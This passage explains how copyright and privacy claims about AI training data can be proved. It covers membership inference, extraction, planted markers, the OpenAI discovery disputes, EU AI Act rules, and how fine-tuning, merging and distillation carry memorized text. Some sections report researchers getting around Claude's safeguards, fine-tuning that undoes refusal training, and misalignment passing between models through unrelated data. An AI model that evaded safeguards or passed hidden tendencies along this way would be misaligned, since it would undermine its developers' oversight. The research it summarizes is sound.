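1. The tester collects a large pool of texts that includes the poem and trains many "reference" models of the same design, each on a random half of the pool. About half of these models train on the poem.
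2. The tester records each reference model's loss on the poem. This gives one range of losses for models that trained on it and another for models that did not.
3. The tester measures the loss of the model under investigation and calculates which range it fits better:

   score = P(loss | trained on the poem) / P(loss | not trained on the poem)

4. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the tester concludes that the poem was in the training data.

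The threshold determines the false positive rate, which is the share of texts outside the training data that the test wrongly flags. Suppose the losses average 2.95 for reference models that trained on the poem and 3.00 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. A rule that flags any loss below 2.93 would catch 34 percent of the models that trained on the poem and wrongly flag 8 percent of the others. Lowering the cutoff to 2.88 would reduce the wrongly flagged share to less than 1 percent, but the rule would then catch only 8 percent of the models that trained on the poem.

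Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters to test how well one can tell whether a text was in a language model's training data. Under typical training conditions, their test scored a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training data less than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Of the 1,000 texts that the test most strongly flagged as training data for one model, 287 had not been in the training data. For many texts, the result could change with the random order of the training data.

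Membership inference is evidence of what the weights were trained on, but only weak evidence of what they contain. The researchers could not realistically extract any of the 713 texts that the test correctly flagged. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

### One text and many texts

An October 2026 experiment shows how hard it is to detect a single text in a model's training data. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the official 50-billion-token middle stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small model with public training data. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched for subject area, length and difficulty, and added one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, to the training data. The developer's own version of the model, trained on otherwise identical data in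 the same order, served as a nearly perfect reference. Even with this reference, the test identified only 3.8 percent of the new documents that the model had trained on once, at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

How far anyone should trust a positive result also depends on how common training texts are among the texts tested. If a share π of them were in the training data, T is the share of those that the test catches and F is the false positive rate, then the share of flagged texts that really were in the data is:

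πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

The test flags 3.8 percent of texts that were in the training data and 1 percent of texts that were not. If half of the tested texts were in the training data, a flagged text has a 79 percent chance of being one of them, but if only one in 500 was, the chance is less than 1 percent. The test could give some support to a novelist with other reasons to suspect a developer, but a company that scanned millions of documents for possible claims would mostly make false accusations.

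The results were much better for repeated texts and for collections. The test detected 79 percent of scientific papers that the model had trained on eight times. With the nearly perfect reference, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection in about 80 percent of attempts, at a 5 percent risk of error. With an earlier published version of the model as the reference, it took 87 pairs. A newspaper with thousands of articles may thus be able to prove that a model trained on its work, even though a poet with one poem cannot, but it would need similar articles that the developer certainly did not use. Banaei and colleagues found that training on some scientific papers made the model better at predicting papers it had never seen, and that this effect was larger than that of training on a particular paper.

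### An error rate nobody can measure

Researchers can measure the false positive rate of a membership inference test when they control the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can measure it for a commercial model. The tester would have to know how the model would behave if the developer had left the text out, but nobody outside the company knows the rest of the dataset, and retraining costs too much.

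Testers often use texts published after the model's training as a substitute. Those texts discuss newer events, so they may be harder for the model to predict for reasons unrelated to membership. An author could use unpublished drafts instead, but the published version also influences what other web pages say. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the novels would still predict the "Harry Potter" version much better, because it trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about him.

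This objection is much less damaging to extraction, and Zhang and colleagues accept extraction of a long, distinctive text as sound proof of training.

Membership inference has another weakness in court, because a developer who expects to be sued can paraphrase texts before training on them. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, fine-tuned models on paraphrases that kept the original meaning and found that leading tests became much less accurate. They consider the tests insufficient evidence on their own.

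### Planted marker texts

An author can prepare evidence by planting a marker. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to the hidden code of an article. If it later suspects a developer of training on the article, it can compare the model's loss on that number with the losses on other nine-digit numbers. If the model never trained on the article, the planted number is no more likely than any other to have one of the lowest losses. If the newspaper counts a rank among the k lowest losses out of N possible numbers as proof, the false positive rate is at most k/N. The newspaper doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the dataset.

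This works only if the model memorizes the marker. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted sentences in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Short and medium-length sentences did not work as markers even when repeated up to 100 times, but longer ones repeated up to 1,000 times did. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) reports that random-looking strings could be reliably detected in a 176-billion-parameter model when they occurred more than 90 times in its training data.

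So much repetition makes markers easy to remove. According to *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), a developer can remove them by deleting duplicate sequences, a routine step in preparing a dataset. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) instead proposes inventing facts about something that does not exist and spreading them across differently worded passages. The author can then ask a chatbot about those facts. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes a marker method meant for court and gives odds of 73 to 1 for one configuration, but the figures come from simulations, so a judge should want results from real models before relying on it.

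| Evidence | What it can show | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Probable training on a large collection or a repeated text | The model's probabilities and good comparison texts | Too many errors for a single text |
| Extraction | The weights contain the text | Access to the model | A failed attempt proves little |
| Planted marker | The developer trained on the marked text | Planting before the developer collects the data | The developer may filter it out |
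| Search of the dataset | The text is in the dataset | The developer's cooperation or a court order | Does not show what the weights retain |

Extraction rarely reveals where the developer got a text. The near-complete *Harry Potter* extracted from Llama might come from a pirated file, from quotations across the web or from both. The source matters for a claim based on piracy. A publisher could trace it by putting a different marker in each licensed edition, but this wouldn't help a novelist whose unmarked book is already in the dataset.

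### Who has to prove what

In a US copyright case, the novelist has to prove that she more likely than not owns the copyright and that the developer more likely than not copied protected parts of her book. The developer then has to prove fair use. Indirect tests have mattered little so far, because the main cases had better evidence. Ertan and colleagues note that the ruling in *Bartz* relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, and OpenAI agreed in Munich that it had trained on the nine song lyrics. The burden of proof matters more if the developer admits nothing. Like Company had this problem in its case against Google, because nothing showed that Google had trained on its articles.

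US plaintiffs have an advantage here because they can demand relevant evidence from the other side before trial. When Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and other authors sued OpenAI, the company agreed to let their representatives inspect its training data. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) describes a secure room and a computer cut off from all networks. The room was at OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to Futurism. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over a complete English dataset, but under a security protocol, with details such as its size kept secret.

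Inspection went worse in the *New York Times* case. OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently, so the newspapers' lawyers and experts flew to San Francisco to search it themselves. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. In November, OpenAI's engineers erased programs and search results from one of the machines. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI blames a setup change that the *Times* had requested, and says that no actual data was lost and the newspaper only had to rerun its searches.

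In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI. In their brief, News Plaintiffs (2026), they allege that the company had search tools all along and had already used them to look for the newspapers' content. The public version of the brief blacks out much of the testimony supporting these allegations. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately comment. In early November the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

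Searching a large dataset is feasible with the right tools. Before their experiment, Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo's training data for overlaps of 40 words or more with their test documents. A court could appoint a neutral expert to run a similar search on the developer's machines and report only the matches. Authors suing the developer would learn whether their text appears in the dataset without seeing the rest of it.

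### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027. European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives developers a form to fill in. They have to:

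- identify the model, the types of data and the rough size of each;
- name the large public datasets they used;
- state whether they licensed data from rights holders or got private data elsewhere;
- describe their web crawlers and list the top 10 percent of scraped domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies;
- state whether they used customers' data or the outputs of other models;
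- explain how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

Developers don't have to list individual works or pages in the summary. If a developer scraped a million domains, it can leave 900,000 off the list. The novelist might find the name of a dataset known to include her book, but the site with the only copy of the poem would probably not appear, and neither would the patient's letter. The summary also doesn't cover what the model memorized. The Commission calls the form a "common minimal baseline" and can ask developers for more detailed documentation in confidence.

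### Proposals to presume use

Several lawmakers want to shift the burden of proof to developers. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* resolution of March 2026 calls for a presumption that a developer used protected works if it has not fully met its transparency duties. The developer could rebut the presumption, but would have to pay reasonable legal costs if the rights holder won. The resolution passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). It asks the Commission to propose a law but does not itself change the law.

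A French bill would instead presume use whenever evidence about the system or its outputs makes it plausible, even if the developer has published everything it must. Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026) stresses that the bill changes the rules of evidence and creates no new right. The Senate passed it unanimously in April 2026, but the National Assembly left it off its June agenda, as ActuIA's *Darcos Bill Dismissed in the Assembly* reports. In the US, the proposed TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena training records, and would presume copying if the developer failed to comply.

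Under the French bill, a membership inference result that is too weak to prove a developer used a work might be enough to make that use plausible. That seems fair if the developer still has its dataset, because it can search the data for the work. It is harder on a small company that fine-tuned someone else's model and never had the original data. A presumption of use would also not establish that the weights contain the work.

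### Deleting data and keeping evidence

A developer needs good records to rebut a presumption of use, but privacy law may require it to delete the data. Deletion can also look like concealment. In the OpenAI litigation, the authors have said they will file a motion over OpenAI's destruction of data related to books, according to the newspapers' brief.

The sharpest conflict so far has been over ChatGPT conversations, which could show how often the model reproduces articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025) to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected that these users had nothing to do with the lawsuit, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they were infringing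 copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to keep new logs that October, by agreement of the parties. OpenAI then had to produce a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The first version of the sample had more than 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it unusable. The newspapers also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after they sued, some in breach of the preservation order.

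EU law offers a partial solution. The right to erasure does not apply to data needed to establish or defend a legal claim, and people can ask a company to store their data but not otherwise use it. A developer facing a lawsuit could therefore restrict access to the disputed data, stop training on it and delete it when the case ends. The exception does not justify keeping all data indefinitely in case someone sues.

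Digital fingerprints can replace some of the data. If a developer deletes a novel but keeps a fingerprint of each passage, an auditor can later check whether a given passage was in the dataset. But fingerprints protect short facts poorly. Anyone with a fingerprint of "Jana Brandt, born on 14 March 1987" could find the birth date by trying each of the 36,500 dates in a century until one matched.

### Protection for researchers

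Outside researchers take legal risks that a court-appointed expert does not. To extract *Harry Potter* from Claude, Ahmed and colleagues had to get around its safeguards. A company's terms of service may forbid this, and the company can close a researcher's account, sue for breach of contract or accuse the researcher of violating hacking laws.

In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy covers tests for security flaws, which might include a model leaking patient records but probably not one reciting a novel. Companies can still sue. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from the US ban on circumventing technical protections so that they could test AI models for bias and other harms. The Copyright Office recommended against it, finding that researchers were mainly obstructed by companies'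 control over accounts, which an exemption would not change. That year hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test models responsibly. Such promises help, but the company being tested decides whom they cover.

European universities have firmer protection. The exception for scientific text and data mining arguably covers analyzing weights, and contracts cannot override the exception. It also lets researchers store their copies securely so that others can verify the results. But it requires lawful access, which is uncertain if the published weights are an infringing copy. It also does not cover journalists or most commercial auditors.

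The gap is most serious for material that is illegal to possess. A researcher who tests whether an image model can reproduce abuse images may commit a crime if the model produces one. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting approved testers, including child protection organizations, check models for this ability. A similar license for privacy and copyright audits could let approved researchers hold the weights and the extracted text, on condition that they keep both secure and report their findings to the developer and the people affected.

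## Safety retraining and models built from other models

If an audit finds a novel in an open-weight model, the same novel may be in hundreds of other models, because developers often build on existing weights. They fine-tune a model, merge it with another, or train a new model on its outputs, a method called distillation. Much safety training is also fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a model that can already write and trains it to refuse dangerous requests. A court order against the original weights could therefore affect safety work that others have built on them.

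### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the old weights and usually changes each of them only a little. One common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves them as they are and learns a correction to add to each table of weights W₀:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

B and A are two narrow tables of numbers. The rank r is their width, and α scales the correction. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, a correction of rank 16 has about 262,000 numbers, compared with 67 million in the full table. The developer can publish the corrections as a separate file, called an adapter, for people to add to the original model.

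Under the copy view, a fine-tuned model is a copy of the novel if someone can still recover the novel from it. In that case, a developer who publishes the full modified weights is distributing the novel, whereas an adapter trained on other texts probably contains none of it. Under the transformation view, the new developer needs its own defense, because fair use depends on what each user does with the work. Someone who fine-tunes a general model to write romance novels may have a weaker defense than the original developer.

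If weights are something new, they have no status to pass on, and the new developer answers only for its own fine-tuning data. Inheritance by origin has the widest reach, covering every later version and even the adapter, because the developer computed the adapter by running the original weights.

### Suppressed text can come back

Companies also fine-tune models to stop them from reciting books, which can hide a memorized text without removing it. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B both as a base model, which simply continues text, and in a version trained to follow instructions. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* tested both versions on the same books, then fine-tuned the instruction-trained version on novels by a different author and tested it again.

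| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Share of a book's words in matching passages |
|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0% |
| After instruction training | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| After further fine-tuning | 49.7% to 80.3% |

Cooper's objection that this study's five-word matches inflate the totals applies here too. But the researchers used the same measure at every stage, and the base model reproduced up to 2,680 words in a row, far too many to have come from the prompt.

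In a separate test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, the researchers fine-tuned three other models on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels, which recovered about as much text. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories recovered almost no long passages. The models had almost certainly been trained on Woolf's novels but not on those stories. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on familiar books restores a model's access to text it already holds.

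A refusal is therefore poor evidence that the weights no longer contain a book. Safeguards against recitation can still support a fair use defense, as they did in *Bartz*. But the researchers, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, warn that safeguards sufficient for fair use today may not remain so once extraction methods improve.

People who fine-tune a model may also release memorized text by accident. About 40 percent of the passages of more than 20 words in which GPT-4o's output matched the book came from a different part of the book than the prompt described. A magazine that fine-tunes a model to write in its house style could print a novelist's paragraph without having asked the model for it.

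### Merging

To merge models of the same design, a developer combines their weights, often by averaging them. Suppose two models started from the same weights W₀, and fine-tuning changed them by a and b. Their average is:

W₀ + a/2 + b/2

If the original model had memorized a novel, both parents and the merged model probably still contain it. If only the first parent memorized a patient's letter, during its fine-tuning, the merged model combines half of the weight changes from that fine-tuning with half of the changes from the second parent's. Only a test can show whether anyone could still recover the letter.

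The copy view thus requires a new test for every merged model. Under the transformation view, whoever merged the models has to justify the result, regardless of what the law allowed the parent models' developers to do. Under the view that weights are something new, merging combines two sets of patterns and copies nobody's work. Under inheritance by origin, one tainted parent taints the merged model, even if it contributes only 1% of the weighted average.

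### Distillation

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from text that an existing model (the teacher) generates, or from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The student doesn't need any of the teacher's weights.

In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measured how much memorized text passes from a teacher model to a student. They fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million web passages, then trained a student with 1.4 billion parameters to match the teacher's probabilities on the same passages. For comparison, they trained another model of the student's size on the passages without a teacher. The teacher completed 0.33 percent of the passages exactly, the comparison model 0.17 percent and the student 0.07 percent. The teacher had memorized 1,955 passages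 that the comparison model had not, and the student had memorized 18 of these. A student trained on text the teacher generated, instead of on its probabilities, memorized 2.7 times as many of them.

Dankers and Raunak (2025) report a less reassuring result in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*. Translation models trained on a teacher model's output, without direct access to the original data, memorized more of that data than models of the same size trained on it directly. On one measure, the difference was 57 percent.

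In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a small network, the teacher, to memorize random labels, which left no pattern to learn. They then trained a second network, the student, on the teacher's probabilities for 60 percent of the items. The student got about half of the remaining labels right. A student trained on the labels alone got about 30 percent right, no better than guessing among three options. In some settings, students recovered every missing label, because enough of the teacher's probabilities reveal its output for any input.

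These networks were tiny, and a novel contains far more information than a set of labels. But the result means a developer can't prove a student is free of an item just by showing that the item was missing from the student's training data.

Under the copy view, a student model that hasn't memorized the novel is not a copy of it, even if its teacher was. Under the transformation view, the student's developer may need no defense if the teacher's outputs contained no protected passages. If weights are something new, neither the teacher nor the student inherits a status from its training data.

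Inheritance by origin is hard to apply to distillation because the chain of models has no obvious end. The web contains a lot of chatbot text, so a developer who scrapes it trains partly on the outputs of earlier models, some of which trained on pirated books. A workable origin rule would need a limit, perhaps covering only developers who deliberately distill a model they know to be unlawful.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

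In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preferences from data that never mentions them, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment.

1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
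3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining answers. The student starts from the same original model as the teacher but never receives the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 of these number lists. A student with a LoRA correction of rank 1, the smallest possible, named the cat 87 percent of the time. When the researchers let training change all the weights freely, the student named it 3 percent of the time. One proposed explanation is that making a model more likely to write "cat" also makes it more likely to write certain unrelated tokens, including some numbers.

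Nief and colleagues called the effect a fragile artifact of LoRA and found that it largely disappeared when the student's general instructions differed between training and testing. Feng and colleagues dispute that LoRA is essential, because full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when they used far more data. They found only weak transfer between models with different starting weights.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to models that process images as well as text. According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026), researchers have also seen student models acquire misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what developers intend, from their teachers.

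These results complicate any rule based only on the content of training data. An inspector who read all 25,800 lists would find nothing about cats and might approve the data as harmless. To predict the data's effect, the inspector would need to know two facts about origin: which model generated the numbers and which model the student started from.

The experiments transferred a single tendency, a preference for cats. They don't show that a novel, which is hundreds of thousands of characters in an exact order, can pass between models in the same way. Copyright law can therefore keep a content test, as long as testers apply it to the student's weights as well as its training data. Safety rules have more reason to track origin, because a harmful tendency could spread through data that passes every filter. But a suspect teacher is only a reason to test the student, since many students in these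 experiments barely acquired the preference.

### What safety work could lose

A developer that retrains from scratch to leave out a disputed work gets different weights. It then has to repeat the safety training, because that training adjusted the old weights. An adapter that made the old model refuse dangerous requests won't work properly on the new one. The developer also has to repeat the safety tests, because a finding that the old model wouldn't help with a cyberattack is weak evidence that the new one won't.

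The developer can reuse its training examples and test questions, and AI companies do much of this work for every new model anyway, so the main loss is time. That loss becomes dangerous if the order takes effect before the replacement is ready, or if a tight deadline leads the developer to skip tests.

Deletion orders can also remove data that safety teams need, because a classifier learns to recognize harmful text from examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) drew keywords from 24,453 documents on dangerous biology and trained a classifier partly on expert-labeled examples to filter out text on the subject. A developer that wants to detect leaked medical letters needs some letters, real or invented. Under an order like Everalbum's, the developer would have to destroy a classifier trained on unlawfully obtained letters, even if it used the classifier only to keep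 such letters out of other models.

Book filters raise the same problem. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that Google's Gemini often returned an empty answer along with the title of the book it would have recited. It infers that Google keeps copies of those books to check outputs against, although digital fingerprints might be enough.

Filtering data before training can make models safer and also benefit the data's owners. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on filtered data. Their strictest filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics but did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on those topics. A few hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo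 earlier safeguards added after training.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information from the prompt. But a model that never learned something is clearly harder to tamper with than one that learned to hide it, and this is probably also true when the material is a novel. Leaving the novel out of the training data from the start also satisfies an origin rule.

The Chinese company Moonshot used a more limited form of filtering for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, filtering lowered the share of tasks solved from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, but the released model still did much better than the earlier Kimi K3, which solved 33.3 percent.

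One likely reason is that Moonshot didn't start from scratch. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model shares K3's base and differs mainly in its later training, so it could keep whatever K3 had learned about attacks. General programming skill probably helps too, and a filter for cyberattack material would leave most of that skill intact.

### The EU's one-third rule

EU law has a rule of thumb for when a modified model counts as a new one. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as publishing the training summary, fall on a model's "provider". The European Commission (2025) takes the view that someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the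 original. For large language models, the number of operations is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6PD operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 70B, that is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Since fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, someone modifying the model would have to train it on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold.

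A modifier who crosses that threshold has to document only the modification and the new training data, so the modified model's summary would not cover a novel in the original dataset.

To decide whether a model is powerful enough to need extra safety checks, the Commission counts the computing used to train every model that went into a merger, but not the computing used to train the teacher model in distillation.

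The guidelines are not binding, and they interpret only the AI Act, so a company can stay far below the threshold and still infringe copyright by distributing the modified weights. The Commission has been able to enforce providers' duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

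### A safety fine-tune that contains a novel

Suppose a company releases an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. A university lab fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of examples to make it refuse to help with fraud or weapons. The lab tests the result for six months and publishes the full modified weights, and several clinics adopt them. Two years later, a court rules that the company's original weights contain an infringing copy of a novel, and the novelist writes to the lab.

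The lab first has to find out whether its version contains the novel. It probably does, because the lab's further training used only one token for every 150,000 in the original training, and such training often leaves memorized books in place. The lab should check the probabilities its model gives to passages from the novel, because a model that still contains the novel may have learned to refuse to recite it.

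| View | The lab's position if its version still holds the novel |
|---|---|
| Copy | It has distributed copies of the novel and needs a defense or a license |
| Transformation | Its safety purpose helps, but publishing weights from which anyone can recover the novel hurts |
| Something new | It owes nothing for the weights, and the novelist can object only to outputs |
| Inheritance by origin | It has to withdraw its version, and would have to even if the novel were gone |

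Good faith does not prevent liability under US copyright law, though a court can reduce statutory damages to $200 per work if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. Under the AI Act, the lab is not a provider, because 100 million tokens is far less than 5 trillion. If the lab had published only an adapter, it would probably not have distributed the novel. But the adapter would be useless to anyone who could no longer get the original weights.

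Once the company releases a retrained model without the novel, the lab can repeat its fine-tuning. This would take about 50 processor hours if the original training took 7 million, as Meta reported for Llama 3.1 70B. Repeating the tests could take another six months. Withdrawing the lab's version in the meantime might make matters worse. Many people already have the original on their computers, and a clinic that loses the safer version may go back to the original, which contains the same novel and has fewer safeguards.

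### Whether safety excuses the infringement

The novelist can reply that the lab's good work doesn't reduce what the company took from her. Almost every large AI company does some safety training, so if that excused infringement, authors would have little protection left. Developers could infringe first and then argue that too many people depend on their safeguards to change anything. The lab also didn't need her novel to make the model safe, since its examples about fraud and weapons would work on a model never trained on it.

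Her reply is convincing on whether the company and the lab infringed, but it doesn't settle what a court should order. US courts consider the public interest before granting an injunction. A court could let the lab keep distributing its version until a retrained model has passed the same safety tests, provided the company pays the novelist for the delay and meets a fixed deadline. It could also order the lab to try to make its version unlearn the novel. The lab would then need to repeat its main safety tests, because unlearning can also weaken the model's refusals.

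A court could allow a safety team to keep a restricted set of harmful or personal examples for training classifiers, but forbid the developer to use them for anything else. The classifiers' weights would also need protection, in case they had memorized some of the examples.

The European Commission has compromised on models that were on the market before August 2025. Their developers don't have to retrain them or make them unlearn data to comply with the AI Act if this is impossible for past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify each case in their copyright policy and training summary. This keeps useful older models available, but it favors developers who kept poor records. A copyright court that took the same approach should at least make the developer pay.

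Such delays are harder to defend in the case of the patient's leaked letter, because money can make up for a few months of lost book sales but not for a revealed diagnosis. The lab should therefore stop distributing weights that can reveal the letter, even if this leaves some users with a less safe model for a while.
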